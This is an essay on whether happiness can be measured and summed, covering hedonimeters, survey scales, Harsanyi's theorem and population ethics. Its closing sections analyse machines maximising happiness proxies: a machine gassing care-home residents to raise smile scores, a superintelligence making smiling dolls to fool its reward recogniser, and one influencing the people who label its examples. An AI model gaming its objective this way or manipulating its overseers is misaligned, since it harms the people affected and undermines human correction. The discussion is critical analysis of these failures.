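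The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of notes on Medina's book about the project, reports that a handful of prototype meters existed and judges that the plan was "very clearly never going to be a thing". Nobody tried it on a national scale, so we can't know how Chileans would have used the meters. The telex network helped the government move essential goods during a truck owners' strike in October 1972, carrying about 2,000 messages a day by Beer's estimate. But the factory software's warnings came too late to prevent much. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project.

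Critics feared that Beer's systems would give the government too much control. The *Observer* exaggerated when it reported in January 1973 that Chile was "run by computer", but Shalizi's notes suggest that the critics had some reason to worry. The system was supposed to give a factory time to solve a problem before anyone higher up was told. In practice, staff alerted the factory, the central telex room and one of the project's directors at the same time. A network of household dials could have lost its safeguards just as easily, and officials might then have learned which homes were unhappy with the government.

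Shalizi also points out that such a system depends on people entering honest figures, and that factory managers might hide problems or exaggerate their distress. Viewers would have had the same temptation. Someone who mildly disliked Allende could turn the pointer to extreme unhappiness and count for as much as someone in despair. Von Wright thought nobody can be mistaken about whether he likes the apple he is eating now, but he added that a polite guest may say he likes it when he doesn't. It is then better to watch the guest's face, but dials in viewers' living rooms would not have allowed that check.

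The meter also did not fully match Beer's larger aims. According to the magazine Red Wedge, he believed the purpose of civilisation was to make as many people as possible happy, and he took his idea of happiness from Aristotle, for whom it meant living well. A person can live well in this sense and still feel miserable while watching television one evening.

### Sixty seconds or ninety

Researchers who rely on people's reports also have to ask for them at the right time. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds, at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but usually hurt less. The students used their free hand to record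 their discomfort throughout. Some did the short trial first and others the long one.

The experimenters then told the students that there would be a third trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32, or 69 per cent, chose the longer one, which had 30 extra seconds of pain but a milder ending. Among the students who had recorded their pain easing at the end, about 80 per cent chose the longer trial.

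Suppose a student records a steady pain of 8 for the first minute and an average of 7 for the next half-minute, ending at 6. Edgeworth's area is 8 × 60 = 480 for the short trial, which stops after the first minute, and 480 + 7 × 30 = 690 for the long one, so the long trial is worse. Kahneman and colleagues explained the choice of the long trial by proposing that people remember an episode by something like the average of its worst moment and its last. That average is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so the student would remember the long trial as less painful.

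The experiment is a problem for anyone who infers utilities from choices, as Card and Good did, because their method would count the extra half-minute of pain as a benefit to these students. A hedonist can say that the students misremembered. Von Wright's account supports this, because he held that a person's judgements about his own past feelings can be false, like his judgements about other people's. Someone who thinks that more than feelings matters could say instead that the students cared how the episode ended, and were entitled to. The experiment can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that a remembered score and a record made at the time measure different things, so a program can't use one in place of the other.

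This seems to favour asking people how they feel as they go about their lives. Crisp thought such repeated reports would suit a hedonist best, but he also listed ways they might go wrong. People may get irritated by constant questions and answer lazily. The questions may interrupt something they would otherwise be enjoying, and a person absorbed in an activity may have to remember how it felt a moment ago. Some cultures encourage people to seem happy and others discourage it, which could distort answers about the present moment as much as answers about a whole life.

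### Marks out of ten

Most data on happiness come from much simpler questions. Surveys ask people to call themselves very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, or to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Researchers usually average the answers, which treats the steps between them as equal. If the answers only rank people's happiness, then, as in the square-root example, a different spacing can change which group has the higher average.

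| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average, scored 0, 1, 2 | Average, scored 0, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Town B | 20% | 45% | 35% | 1.15 | 1.85 |

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang pointed out that each survey answer covers a range of feeling, so the data don't show how happy the very happy are. Economists often assume that happiness follows a bell curve, but they could equally well assume a curve with a long upper tail, in which a few people are extraordinarily happy. If one group's happiness varies more than another's, stretching the scale enough will reverse the order of their averages. Bond and Lang could reverse the standard results in all nine prominent areas of happiness research they examined, using transformations of the scale that they considered plausible.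 They also tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way, and consistently found that the groups do not.

The argument is mathematically correct, but it doesn't show that every reversal is equally believable. In the two-town example, B overtakes A only if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is more than twice the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy". That could be true, but anyone who relies on it should give a reason. If 50 per cent of A were very happy, 40 per cent pretty happy and 10 per cent not too happy, A would stay ahead of B whatever the spacing between the three answers, as long as everyone meant the same thing by them.

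Some indirect evidence suggests that people space their answers fairly evenly. In *On the curvature of the reporting function from objective reality to subjective feelings* (2008), the economist Andrew Oswald studied height, which can be measured independently. When people marked on a line how tall they felt, their answers rose roughly linearly with their real height. Happiness might be different, because people can learn how tall they are from rulers and doorways but have no comparable way to learn how happy they are.

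Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, looked at what people did after giving their feelings a score. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that had followed people in Germany, Australia and Britain over four decades. A single score predicted a person's later actions better than a set of economic and social facts about them. People who gave lower scores were more likely to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood, and to end up in hospital. The relationship was fairly close to a straight line, so the chance of leaving fell by about as much between scores of 4 and 5 as between 7 and 8.

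This is strong evidence that the scores are not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that each step on the scale is an equal amount of feeling, because the relationship between scores and actions can be a straight line even if feelings have a curved relationship to both. Suppose the strength of a feeling is the square of the score, so that scores of 2, 4 and 6 stand for feelings of 4, 16 and 36. If the chance of quitting a job falls in proportion to the square root of the feeling, it will fall by the same amount from 2 to 4 as from 4 to 6, although the feeling increases by 12 in the first step and 20 in the second. Kaiser and Oswald find it puzzling that people can use a scale so successfully when no true scale exists.

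### Deciding with a rough scale

When one person compares feelings of the same kind at the time, the evidence supports ranking them and roughly judging how far apart they are. Nadia can tell that her shoulder hurts more than it did last week, and perhaps that it has got much worse. If she says it hurts exactly twice as much, the two ways of measuring loudness give us reason to doubt that figure. She can often say which of two different kinds of pleasure she prefers, but the size of the gap between singing and swimming depends on how they are converted to one scale, which her feelings don't determine. At best, then, pleasures of different kinds can be partly ranked, with some differences that are obviously large.

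The zero point is easier to establish, because people can usually tell whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. A program could therefore record the sign of a feeling with some confidence. It couldn't get the sign from a life-satisfaction score, because nobody has shown that people feel neutral at 5 out of 10. Even with a true zero, the program would still need to know how much pleasure a unit of pain offsets, and it could use a range of rates. If Nadia's swim gives her 6 units of pleasure and 1 of pain, and a unit of pain offsets between 1 and 5 units of pleasure, the evening is worth between 1 and 5, which is good at any rate in the range. If the pain is 2 units, the evening is worth anything from −4 to 4, and the program should leave the decision to her.

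The scores support rough comparisons between large groups whose members use the scale in similar ways. If 10,000 commuters report much lower satisfaction than 10,000 similar people who work near home, individual habits of answering will probably cancel out, unless commuters as a group tend to give low scores. Tomasz and Nadia are only two people, so their habits don't cancel out. The council can be sure that he suffers more if he breaks his leg than she does if the choir skips a week. But it can't tell from his 7 and her 6 that he enjoys the pool more than she enjoys the choir. A program that subtracts one score from the other assumes that a point represents the same amount of enjoyment for both of them, which nobody has measured.

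## Can moments and lives be added together?

Suppose that Edgeworth's hedonimeter existed and had recorded how Nadia and Tomasz felt at every moment of their lives, in the same unit and with a true zero. The council could then add up the readings for the pool and for the choir's hall, but it could also look at averages, at the worst-off swimmer, or at whether people's lives are getting better. The simple hedonist thinks that only the total matters, first within one life and then across all of them. For a life that lasts from time 0 to time T, lifetime welfare is

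W = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt.

### What the integral assumes

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out what someone has to believe to rank experiences this way. They start from utility profiles, which are records of u(t) over some stretch of time, and assume that we can join profiles end to end. They then impose three conditions:

1. Adding a neutral stretch, in which the person feels neither good nor bad, does not change a profile's total.
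2. Raising u(t) at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of a profile with a better part makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after.

Together with a technical requirement of continuity, these imply that the better profile is the one with the larger value of ∫ v(u(t)) dt. Here v is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral feeling the value 0. It is needed because the readings might show only the order of feelings and where zero lies, and v turns them into amounts of value. If the readings also show the relative sizes of differences, a fourth condition can take the place of the third:

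4. Raising two profiles by the same amount for the same length of time does not change which is better.

This gives the plain integral. Suppose two identical profiles each have one decade at level x and a second at level 0. If the second decade of one and the first decade of the other are both raised by e, the profiles must remain equally good, so v(x) + v(e) = v(x + e). The only functions of this kind that satisfy the equation for every x and e are straight lines through zero, so an extra unit of pleasure adds as much to a blissful hour as to a dull one.

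Under either version, the total depends only on the time spent at each level, not on the order of the moments. One objection is that a beer after a football match is usually better than a beer before it. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, gives the match a 6 and the beer a 7 in the usual order, a total of 13. In the reverse order, the beer gets a 5 and the match, played on a full stomach, a −3, a total of 2. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin had already answered this kind of objection. They add feelings, not events, so the reading for the match already includes any effect of the beer. Mitrouchev is not satisfied with this answer, but his two evenings contain different feelings, so the integral ranks them correctly. A counterexample would need the same readings in a different order.

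But this answer makes the sum less useful for planning. Nadia can't add her usual readings for swimming and singing to predict how good an evening with both would be, because the swim may leave her too tired to enjoy the choir. *Back to Kahneman*, a 2024 article, argues that it may be hard to find stretches of experience that are fully independent of the others we might combine them with. The scale also has to stay the same throughout. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin admitted that it probably differs between a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult, and a lifetime integral has to include both.

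### A life that rises and a life that falls

Twenty-one years after the article, Daniel Kahneman told an interviewer that he had lost faith in the project. Mitrouchev quotes him as saying that people "don't want to be happy" in the moment-by-moment sense he had studied, but want to be satisfied with the story they tell about their lives. A hedonist can reply that people may want something other than what is good for them. But some philosophers think the story affects how good the life is.

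One 80-year life might have an average well-being of 2 for the first twenty years, then 4, 6 and 8 over the next three twenty-year periods. Another might have the same levels in reverse. The integral of well-being over time is 400 for both. The philosopher David Velleman compared lives like these in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), one starting in deprivation and ending in a peaceful retirement, the other going from a blissful childhood to a miserable old age. He thought most people would find the rising life better, even if they agreed that the sums were equal.

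Anyone who values improvement for its own sake must reject the condition about neutral stretches. Twenty neutral years followed by twenty happy ones are an improvement, and the same years in the opposite order are a decline, but the condition makes both exactly as good as the twenty happy years alone. According to Fletcher's *All's Well That Ends Well?*, the philosophers Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm value improvement for its own sake.

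Velleman thought that improvement matters because of what it usually means. He suspected that a politician choosing between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties would be indifferent if he knew nothing else about his life. The politician would care only if he knew that the later success would come at the end of a long struggle, or that the early success would come before a collapse. Velleman also described two people who each have ten bad years of marriage followed by contentment. One divorces and is happy with somebody else, while the other's marriage recovers and she comes to see the bad years as its foundation. He thought the second life may be better even if both people feel equally well at every moment, because its bad years were not wasted.

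Hedonists usually suspect that we have failed to imagine equal sums. We may picture the old person in the falling life brooding over what she has lost, and count that unhappiness again although the total already includes it. Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* adds that we tend to judge a whole life from our own age onwards. In the example above, a reader aged 40 who looks ahead sees 280 units left in the rising life and only 120 in the falling one. This explains well why the rising life appeals to us, and we could test it by asking about two people who died a century ago. But it does not explain our reaction to the two marriages, which are equally happy at every age. To answer that case, hedonists have to say that a story matters only when it affects how someone feels, and that people who disagree are judging how good the life is as a story.

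Velleman also pointed out that if the value of a life is the sum of its moments, a happy childhood is like money in the bank, since it raises the lowest total the life could fall to. He thought nobody reads a biography this way. A hedonist might reasonably think we should, because nothing that happens to a woman at 60 changes the fact that she was happy at six.

The value of a life can still be a sum of its moments if the value of each moment depends on the story of the whole life. Fletcher attributes this kind of view to the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who held that O. J. Simpson's early triumph in American football was worth less to him, even at the time, because of his later disgrace. On this view, a program would have to go back and lower its entry for a day that had felt wonderful. u(t) would no longer measure a feeling, and no hedonimeter could record it on the day. Fletcher himself proposes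 giving extra weight to how well someone is doing at the end of life. That is easy to write as a formula, but the program can't identify which moments to weight until the person dies.

### A very long, very faint pleasure

Addition gives stranger results when lives differ in length. Eighty years at level 10 add up to 800, and 100,000 years at level 0.01 add up to 1,000. A hedonist should therefore prefer the second life, even though every day in it is only barely pleasant.

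Roger Crisp turned this into a story in his 1997 book on Mill, in a passage quoted on BLTC Research's website. An angel offers a soul the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at 77, or that of an oyster, whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul chooses Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life is at level 10 and the oyster's at 0.01, the oyster's total exceeds Haydn's after 77,000 years.

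Some utilitarians accept this. *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a blog post, does so, and its subtitle advises readers to be an eternal oyster. Utilitarians can argue that nobody has any feeling for how long 77,000 years is, so our reluctance is poor evidence. It is harder for them to object that the oyster would get bored, because boredom that made its life worse would lower the reading below 0.01, and in the example the reading stays at 0.01.

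Mill would answer that Haydn's pleasures are also better in quality. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that quality and quantity are independent features of a pleasure that we can trade off against each other, and that this lets Mill respond to the oyster example while remaining a hedonist. But if the trade-off has a fixed rate, a long enough oyster life still outweighs Haydn's. If each unit of Haydn's pleasure counts for fifty of the oyster's, the oyster needs 3.85 million years instead of 77,000.

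The function v helps in the same way. If v squares the level of a pleasure, the 80-year life is worth 80 × 100 = 8,000 and the faint one is worth 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. The faint life would now have to last 80 million years to catch up. For it never to catch up, v would have to give a pleasure of 0.01 no value at all, and then 80 years of such pleasure would be no better than 80 years of feeling nothing.

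A more practical reason to distrust the comparison is that it depends heavily on where zero is set. If zero is too low by just 0.005, the long life contains 500 units, half as many as recorded, while the 80-year life loses less than half a unit. If zero is too low by 0.02, the long life consists of 100,000 slightly unpleasant years. Nobody has shown that people can locate the neutral point to within a thousandth of the distance between it and a good day.

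### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians add up the moments of one life. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* explains that they also trade harms to one person against benefits to another. Smart supported this second step only with his example of the dentist's chair, although John Harsanyi had offered a proof in 1955.

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises. Each person's preferences between risky prospects satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. So do the preferences of society, or of an impartial observer who judges on its behalf. And society's preferences follow people's own when they all agree, so that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too. It follows that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

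W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ.

A simple case shows where the addition comes from. One coin toss gives Nadia and Tomasz a utility of 1 each if it lands heads and 0 each if it lands tails. Another gives 1 to Nadia and 0 to Tomasz on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each of them expects 0.5 from either toss and is indifferent between them, so society must be indifferent as well. Since society also goes by expected value,

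½W(1,1) + ½W(0,0) = ½W(1,0) + ½W(0,1).

If we set W(0,0) to 0, the value of both people having 1 is the value of only Nadia having it plus the value of only Tomasz having it.

The result is remarkable because none of the premises mentions adding. But a critic can reject a premise, as the example shows. Nadia and Tomasz always end up equal after the first toss and never after the second, so someone who cares about equality may prefer the first even though neither of them does. Someone who thinks a hospital should draw lots for its only dialysis machine also has to reject a premise. If it is equally good for either of two patients to get the machine, an observer who maximises expected value can't think it better to toss a coin than to hand it to one of them. *Utilitarianism With and Without Expected Utility*, by McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, reaches Harsanyi's conclusion without assuming that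 society maximises expected utility, but its theorems still give no weight to equality of outcomes or of chances.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem may not be about welfare at all, and John Weymark developed the objection further. Greaves explains it in *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. According to the objection, Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent people's choices between gambles, but he has not connected those numbers with well-being. Suppose Nadia and Tomasz both dislike gambling with their happiness, so that each one's utility is the square root of their happiness. Adding their utilities would then not give their total happiness.

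| | Nadia's happiness | Tomasz's happiness | Total happiness | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 9 | 18 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Plan B | 25 | 0 | 25 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum favours plan A, and Bentham's favours plan B. A hedonist therefore can't use Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up pleasure, because the theorem concerns a different sum.

Greaves defends Harsanyi. One possible defence is that "well-being" has no exact numerical scale of its own, so the numbers from gambles are as good a scale as any. That may satisfy someone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one prefers, but it can't satisfy anyone who agrees with Edgeworth that pleasure comes in definite amounts, because for them the table's first three columns are facts about the world. A hedonist might do better with *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited* (2025), which assumes that lifetime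 well-being is the integral of momentary utility and derives the utilitarian total from weak conditions about treating people alike and preferring outcomes that are better for them. It starts from well-being rather than gambles, but anyone who agrees with Velleman about the two marriages will reject its assumption about lifetime well-being.

Harsanyi's weights also need a source. Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, points out that an ideal observer could choose them, but none of us knows how such an observer would compare Nadia with Tomasz. In Harsanyi's second argument, people choose a society without knowing who they will be in it. With an equal chance of being anyone, they choose the society with the highest average utility. Binmore thinks this argument has the same gap, because these people would still need a way to compare one life with another.

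### The utility monster

Even with agreed weights, maximising a sum favours whoever gains the most utility from resources. In 1974 Nozick imagined a "utility monster", which gains far more utility from whatever other people give up than they lose. If each of a thousand villagers would lose 20 units by handing over their winter food, and the monster would gain 30 units from each share, the total would rise by 10,000. Maximising the sum would therefore require all the villagers to hand over their food and starve.

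Edgeworth's rule for distributing wealth has the same result, because the monster, unlike the people he had in mind, never gets less pleasure from each extra pound. Utilitarians can reply that no such creature exists and that human pleasure probably has a ceiling. That is true as far as anyone knows, but it makes the villagers' claim to their food depend on how much pleasure someone else can feel. I. J. Good's pleasure-fields would be utility monsters if anyone could make them, whereas his billions of rats would produce the greater total because there are so many of them. Maximising the average doesn't help the villagers either, because the number of creatures is a thousand and one in both cases, so whatever raises the total also raises the average.

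### Total or average

The total and the average can rank populations differently when the number of people changes. The example of the long, faint life can be recast as a choice between two populations: 80 people who each have a lifetime welfare of 10, or 100,000 people who each have 0.01. The larger population has the larger total, 1,000 to 800, but the lower average. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. *Person-affecting utilitarianism* reports another common complaint, that judging by the total treats people as containers of utility, replaceable by others that hold the same amount.

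The 80 people rank higher on average, by 10 to 0.01, but averaging gives bad results in other cases. If ten people live in torment at −10, adding ten more at −8 raises the average to −9, so creating ten people who will suffer terribly counts as an improvement. If three people are at 10, 10 and 4, the average rises from 8 to 10 when the third disappears. Averaging over everyone who ever lives can avoid this last result, because a person who is killed has a shorter life but still counts in the average. But whether a couple should have a child then depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

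A third rule subtracts a fixed amount, c, from each person's welfare before adding. Rusonik and Gilboa note that a c above zero avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. With c = 1, the 80 people score 80 × 9 = 720 and the 100,000 score 100,000 × (−0.99) = −99,000. However, adding a hundred people with slightly good lives (0.4 each) scores −60, while adding one person in agony (−50) scores −51, so the rule ranks adding the person in agony as better.

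Philosophers have not found a rule that avoids every result of this sort. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) derives total utilitarianism from fairly weak conditions about risk and about improving individual lives. This makes the theory harder to reject, but doesn't make its conclusions more acceptable. Simmons rejected the total, the average and the view that numbers don't count. He concluded that "more pleasure" and "less suffering" each stand for a collection of principles, some more secure than others. That may accurately describe what people think, but a program would need a rule for choosing between the principles when they conflict.

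### Correcting for inequality

Neither a total nor an average depends on how happiness is distributed among people, so several writers have tried to build equality into the formula. In *Distributive Justice* (1966), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed an "effective average", usually stated as the mean minus half the standard deviation, a measure of how far people's scores typically lie from the mean.

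Ten people at 5 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0, so their effective average is 5. If one of them rises to 15 and the others stay at 5, the mean rises to 6, but the standard deviation rises to 3, and the effective average falls to 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. By this index, the change is for the worse, even though one person is much happier and nobody is less happy.

The size of the gain has nothing to do with this. If n people are equally happy and one of them gains an amount d, the effective average changes by

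(d/n) × (1 − ½√(n − 1)).

This is negative whenever n is more than 5. When one person in a group of equals gains, the formula's result rises if the group has four people, stays the same if it has five, and falls if it has six. This happens because Rescher's formula penalises any difference between people, including one created by a gain. Harsanyi's third premise rules out formulas like this, because it requires society to approve of a change that someone wants and nobody minds.

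One could give priority to the worse off without such a formula by adding up the square roots of people's welfare. If ten people are each at 5, raising one of them to 15 increases that total from about 22.4 to 24.0. Any gain to anyone increases the total, but a gain of 1 adds more when it goes to someone at 5 than to someone at 15.

In an article on brain stimulation in the journal *Medical Hypotheses*, Lewis Mancini (1986) proposed measuring the quality of the world by dividing the sum of everyone's well-being scores by their standard deviation, whereas Rescher had used subtraction. Mancini compared the result to the Dow Jones Index and hoped it might show whether the lot of humankind was improving.

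| Two people's scores | Sum | Standard deviation | Mancini's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 7 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 and 2.1 | 4.1 | 0.05 | 82 |
| 18 and 14 | 32 | 2 | 16 |
| −9 and −7 | −16 | 1 | −16 |
| −16 and 0 | −16 | 8 | −2 |

Two barely happy people get a ratio five times as high as two very happy people because their happiness levels are closer together. Since the sum is divided by the standard deviation, a small enough difference between people can outweigh any amount of happiness, and the ratio is undefined when everyone is equally happy. If everyone becomes twice as happy, the sum and the standard deviation both double, so the ratio stays at 16 and doesn't reflect the improvement the index was meant to detect. When people are suffering, greater inequality raises the ratio for the same total. The last pair scores higher than the one before it, although their total suffering is the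 same and one person now bears all of it.

### Good's four difficulties

Using a plain sum still requires deciding how much each person counts. In his essay on ethical machines, Good named four difficulties in doing so: how to compare one person with another, how much to favour one's own group, how much to discount the future, and how to weight animals by their awareness.

Binmore suggests that each culture has evolved standards for comparing one person's welfare with another's, which people already use when they decide who should get what. Harsanyi's example of such a comparison was someone who can't use an expensive opera ticket and has to guess which of two friends would enjoy it more. If Binmore is right, a machine could learn the weights these standards give to different people's welfare by observation, but it would also pick up whatever prejudices went into them.

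Favouring one's own group can defeat its own purpose when several groups do it, even though it seems harmless in a parent. Suppose that two towns can each take a measure that raises its own residents' total by 10 units and reduces the other town's by 50. Each town's program gives outsiders a weight of 0.1, so it scores the measure at 10 − 5 = 5 and recommends it. If both towns follow the recommendation, each ends up 40 units worse off. Programs that counted everyone equally would have scored the measure at −40 and rejected it.

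If future happiness is discounted at 1 per cent a year, a person living 100 years from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a person living today, and one living 500 years from now less than 0.01 times as much. A machine using this rate would give one person a unit of happiness now even if 140 people 500 years from now each lost a unit as a result. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin rejected discounting because the happiness in an experience does not depend on when someone considers it. Mitrouchev describes Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought it just as arbitrary to care less about a pain because it is more than a year away.

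A discount is easier to justify if the 1 per cent is the yearly chance that humanity dies out. Such a probability belongs in any calculation of expected utility, and the machine could lower the rate by making extinction less likely, which is close to what Good had proposed in 1962. But with no discount at all, a future that goes on for ever at a steady level of happiness has an infinite total, and so does one that is twice as happy, so the totals can't show which is better.

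Weighting animals by awareness would let Good deal with his rats. If a rat counts for a thousandth of a person, five billion blissful rats are worth as much as five million blissful people, and if it counts for a hundredth, fifty million. But it is hard to see what the weight would represent. If a rat's dimmer awareness makes its pleasure fainter, a hedonimeter would already show a lower reading, and applying the weight would count the difference twice. If the rat feels exactly as much pleasure as a person does, a hedonist has no reason to count it for less. The weight could sensibly represent the chance that an animal feels anything at all. But for rats that chance is surely much higher than one in a thousand, and the higher it is, the more of the world's resources they would receive.

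## What happens when a machine maximises the number?

Suppose everyone agreed on a unit of happiness, a zero point, a way of adding up lives and a weight for a rat's happiness. The council could then use the formula to judge the two or three proposals in front of it. A machine with the same formula as its objective function must search through every act open to it and pick the one that scores highest. The machine may not be able to find that act, and if it does, people may not want the act carried out.

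### Finding the best act

In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser asked whether a computer could work out what a theory like Bentham's requires. A utilitarian has to forecast an act's consequences for everyone affected, and those consequences have no natural end, so a program that tried to add them all up might never finish. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Allen recalled that a leading AI researcher had listed machine ethics among the topics where philosophers could help. Allen, Wallach and Smit observed in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) that philosophers typically studied moral agency without considering whether anyone could apply their theories mechanically.

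Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to remind Nadia about choir practice. If she goes, she may meet someone and have a child with him, and the child's descendants will affect other people for centuries. The effects of a birth may well grow over time, although Smart thought that remote effects usually die away like ripples on a pond. A better utilitarian reply is that the robot has no more reason to expect such a meeting at choir practice than anywhere else, so these possibilities cancel out in the expected totals.

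Engineers often discount the future so that an endless sum stays finite. If each day counts for 99 per cent as much as the day before, 1 unit a day for ever adds up to 100 units instead of infinity. But a hedonist who thinks happiness counts equally whenever it occurs can't use this method.

The calculation can take too long even when the machine considers only a short future. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke (2024) imagined a machine with an oracle that gives, in one step, the amount of good any plan would do. Choosing one act out of ten takes ten queries. But acts can change each other's effects, so a machine that may perform several of them has to check every combination in every order. Giving a patient medicine before lunch, for example, may not have the same result as giving it after.

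| Available acts | Plans, ignoring order | Plans, counting order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about a millisecond to check the million or so unordered plans for 20 acts, but about 210 years to check the ordered ones.

Real machines have no oracle, so they must make their own forecasts. A common method is to draw a network of causes and effects and calculate the probability of each event from the events that influence it. Stenseke reports proofs that no known method does this efficiently for every network, and that even approximate answers can be just as hard to compute. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

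A program also has to decide which facts to include before it can forecast anything. Allen and colleagues imagine a driverless train that knows there are five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. The colour of the workers' jackets seems irrelevant, unless it explains why the child has seen the train and they haven't. Checking every fact for relevance would take too long. In *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, Beavers (2011) names this "moral frame problem" as a particular obstacle to building a utilitarian or Kantian machine.

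### Rules of thumb

Utilitarians can answer that the total is a standard for judging acts rather than a procedure for choosing them. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick all held this view. A machine could follow rules that roughly maximise the total and calculate only when the rules conflict, much as Hare recommended for people.

Game-playing programs show how well maximising a number can work. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described draughts programs in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). They gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces won and freedom to move, and chose the move with the best score rather than working through every possible game. From time to time they stopped playing and adjusted the weights to fit the games they had won. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and adjusting, they could beat the people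 who had programmed them.

But these programs could use the results of their games to correct their rules. A utilitarian machine has much less to go on, because it gets no result showing whether the world's total happiness ended up higher than it would have been otherwise. Wiener also noticed that the draughts programs played clumsily near the end of a game, when the weights that had worked earlier no longer suited the nearly empty board. Rules for promoting happiness could fail in the same way if a machine changed the world enough.

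Stenseke adds that an approximation may be much worse than the best plan. If the best plan is worth 100 and the best one the machine can find is worth 50, someone has to decide whether 50 is acceptable. I think this objection matters less than it seems, because people don't find the best plan either, and a machine that reached 50 where they reach 30 would be worth having. The tractability results mean that a machine can't be guaranteed to find the best act, but it could still choose well. Many of the hard cases also become easy when there are few options or the acts don't affect each other.

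They also give little protection against a bad formula, because a machine that fails to find the highest score can still find one far above anything its programmers had in mind.

### A colourful imitation

Wiener was worried about machines that act faster than people can follow. If we cannot interrupt such a machine once it has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might likewise sacrifice national survival to win on points, if the rules for victory left survival out.

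Wiener thought an off switch was not enough, because people also need to know when to use it. He compared people without that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he cannot sense the position of his legs. Beer's household dials were meant to supply that kind of information.

A measure that helps a person choose well can lead a machine to choose badly. Suppose a care home scores activities by how much the residents smile. Bingo scores 5 and singing scores 7, and the residents do enjoy singing more, so a manager who uses the score to choose between them will choose well. A machine that maximises smiles may also consider pumping laughing gas through the ventilation, which scores 40 but makes everyone ill. The manager could rely on the score because she hadn't thought of options like laughing gas. The more options a machine considers, the more likely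 it is that one of them has a score far above its real value, and the machine will pick that one if nothing else scores higher.

### Smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed something close to the care home's score. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motive, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

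In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that a superintelligent machine might satisfy this motive by filling the reachable universe with microscopic smiling faces. He argued that because every happy person in the training pictures has a smiling face, "happy person" and "thing shaped like a smiling face" fit the pictures equally well. The two descriptions differ only in cases that the pictures leave out, and a powerful machine could create enormous numbers of such cases.

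Critics had already made a version of this objection online, and Hibbard replied to it in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). He called it absurd to assume that people would be better than a superintelligent machine at recognising human beings and their happiness. He added that machines, like people, must constantly relearn how to recognise the expressions they care about.

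Such a machine could surely tell a doll from a person, as Hibbard says, but it might still make the dolls if its reward comes from a recogniser that they satisfy. Greater intelligence would then help it find things that fool the recogniser. Relearning helps only if something corrects the recogniser's mistakes. If people do this by labelling new examples, the machine can increase its reward by influencing them.

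By 2005 Hibbard had also revised what the machine should value, choosing expressions of long-term satisfaction with life over immediate pleasure. He wanted it to concentrate on the least happy people, so that a majority could not gain by oppressing a minority. He saw that a machine might then raise the minimum by killing people whose misery it could not relieve, so he suggested continuing to count the dead at the lowest possible level of happiness.

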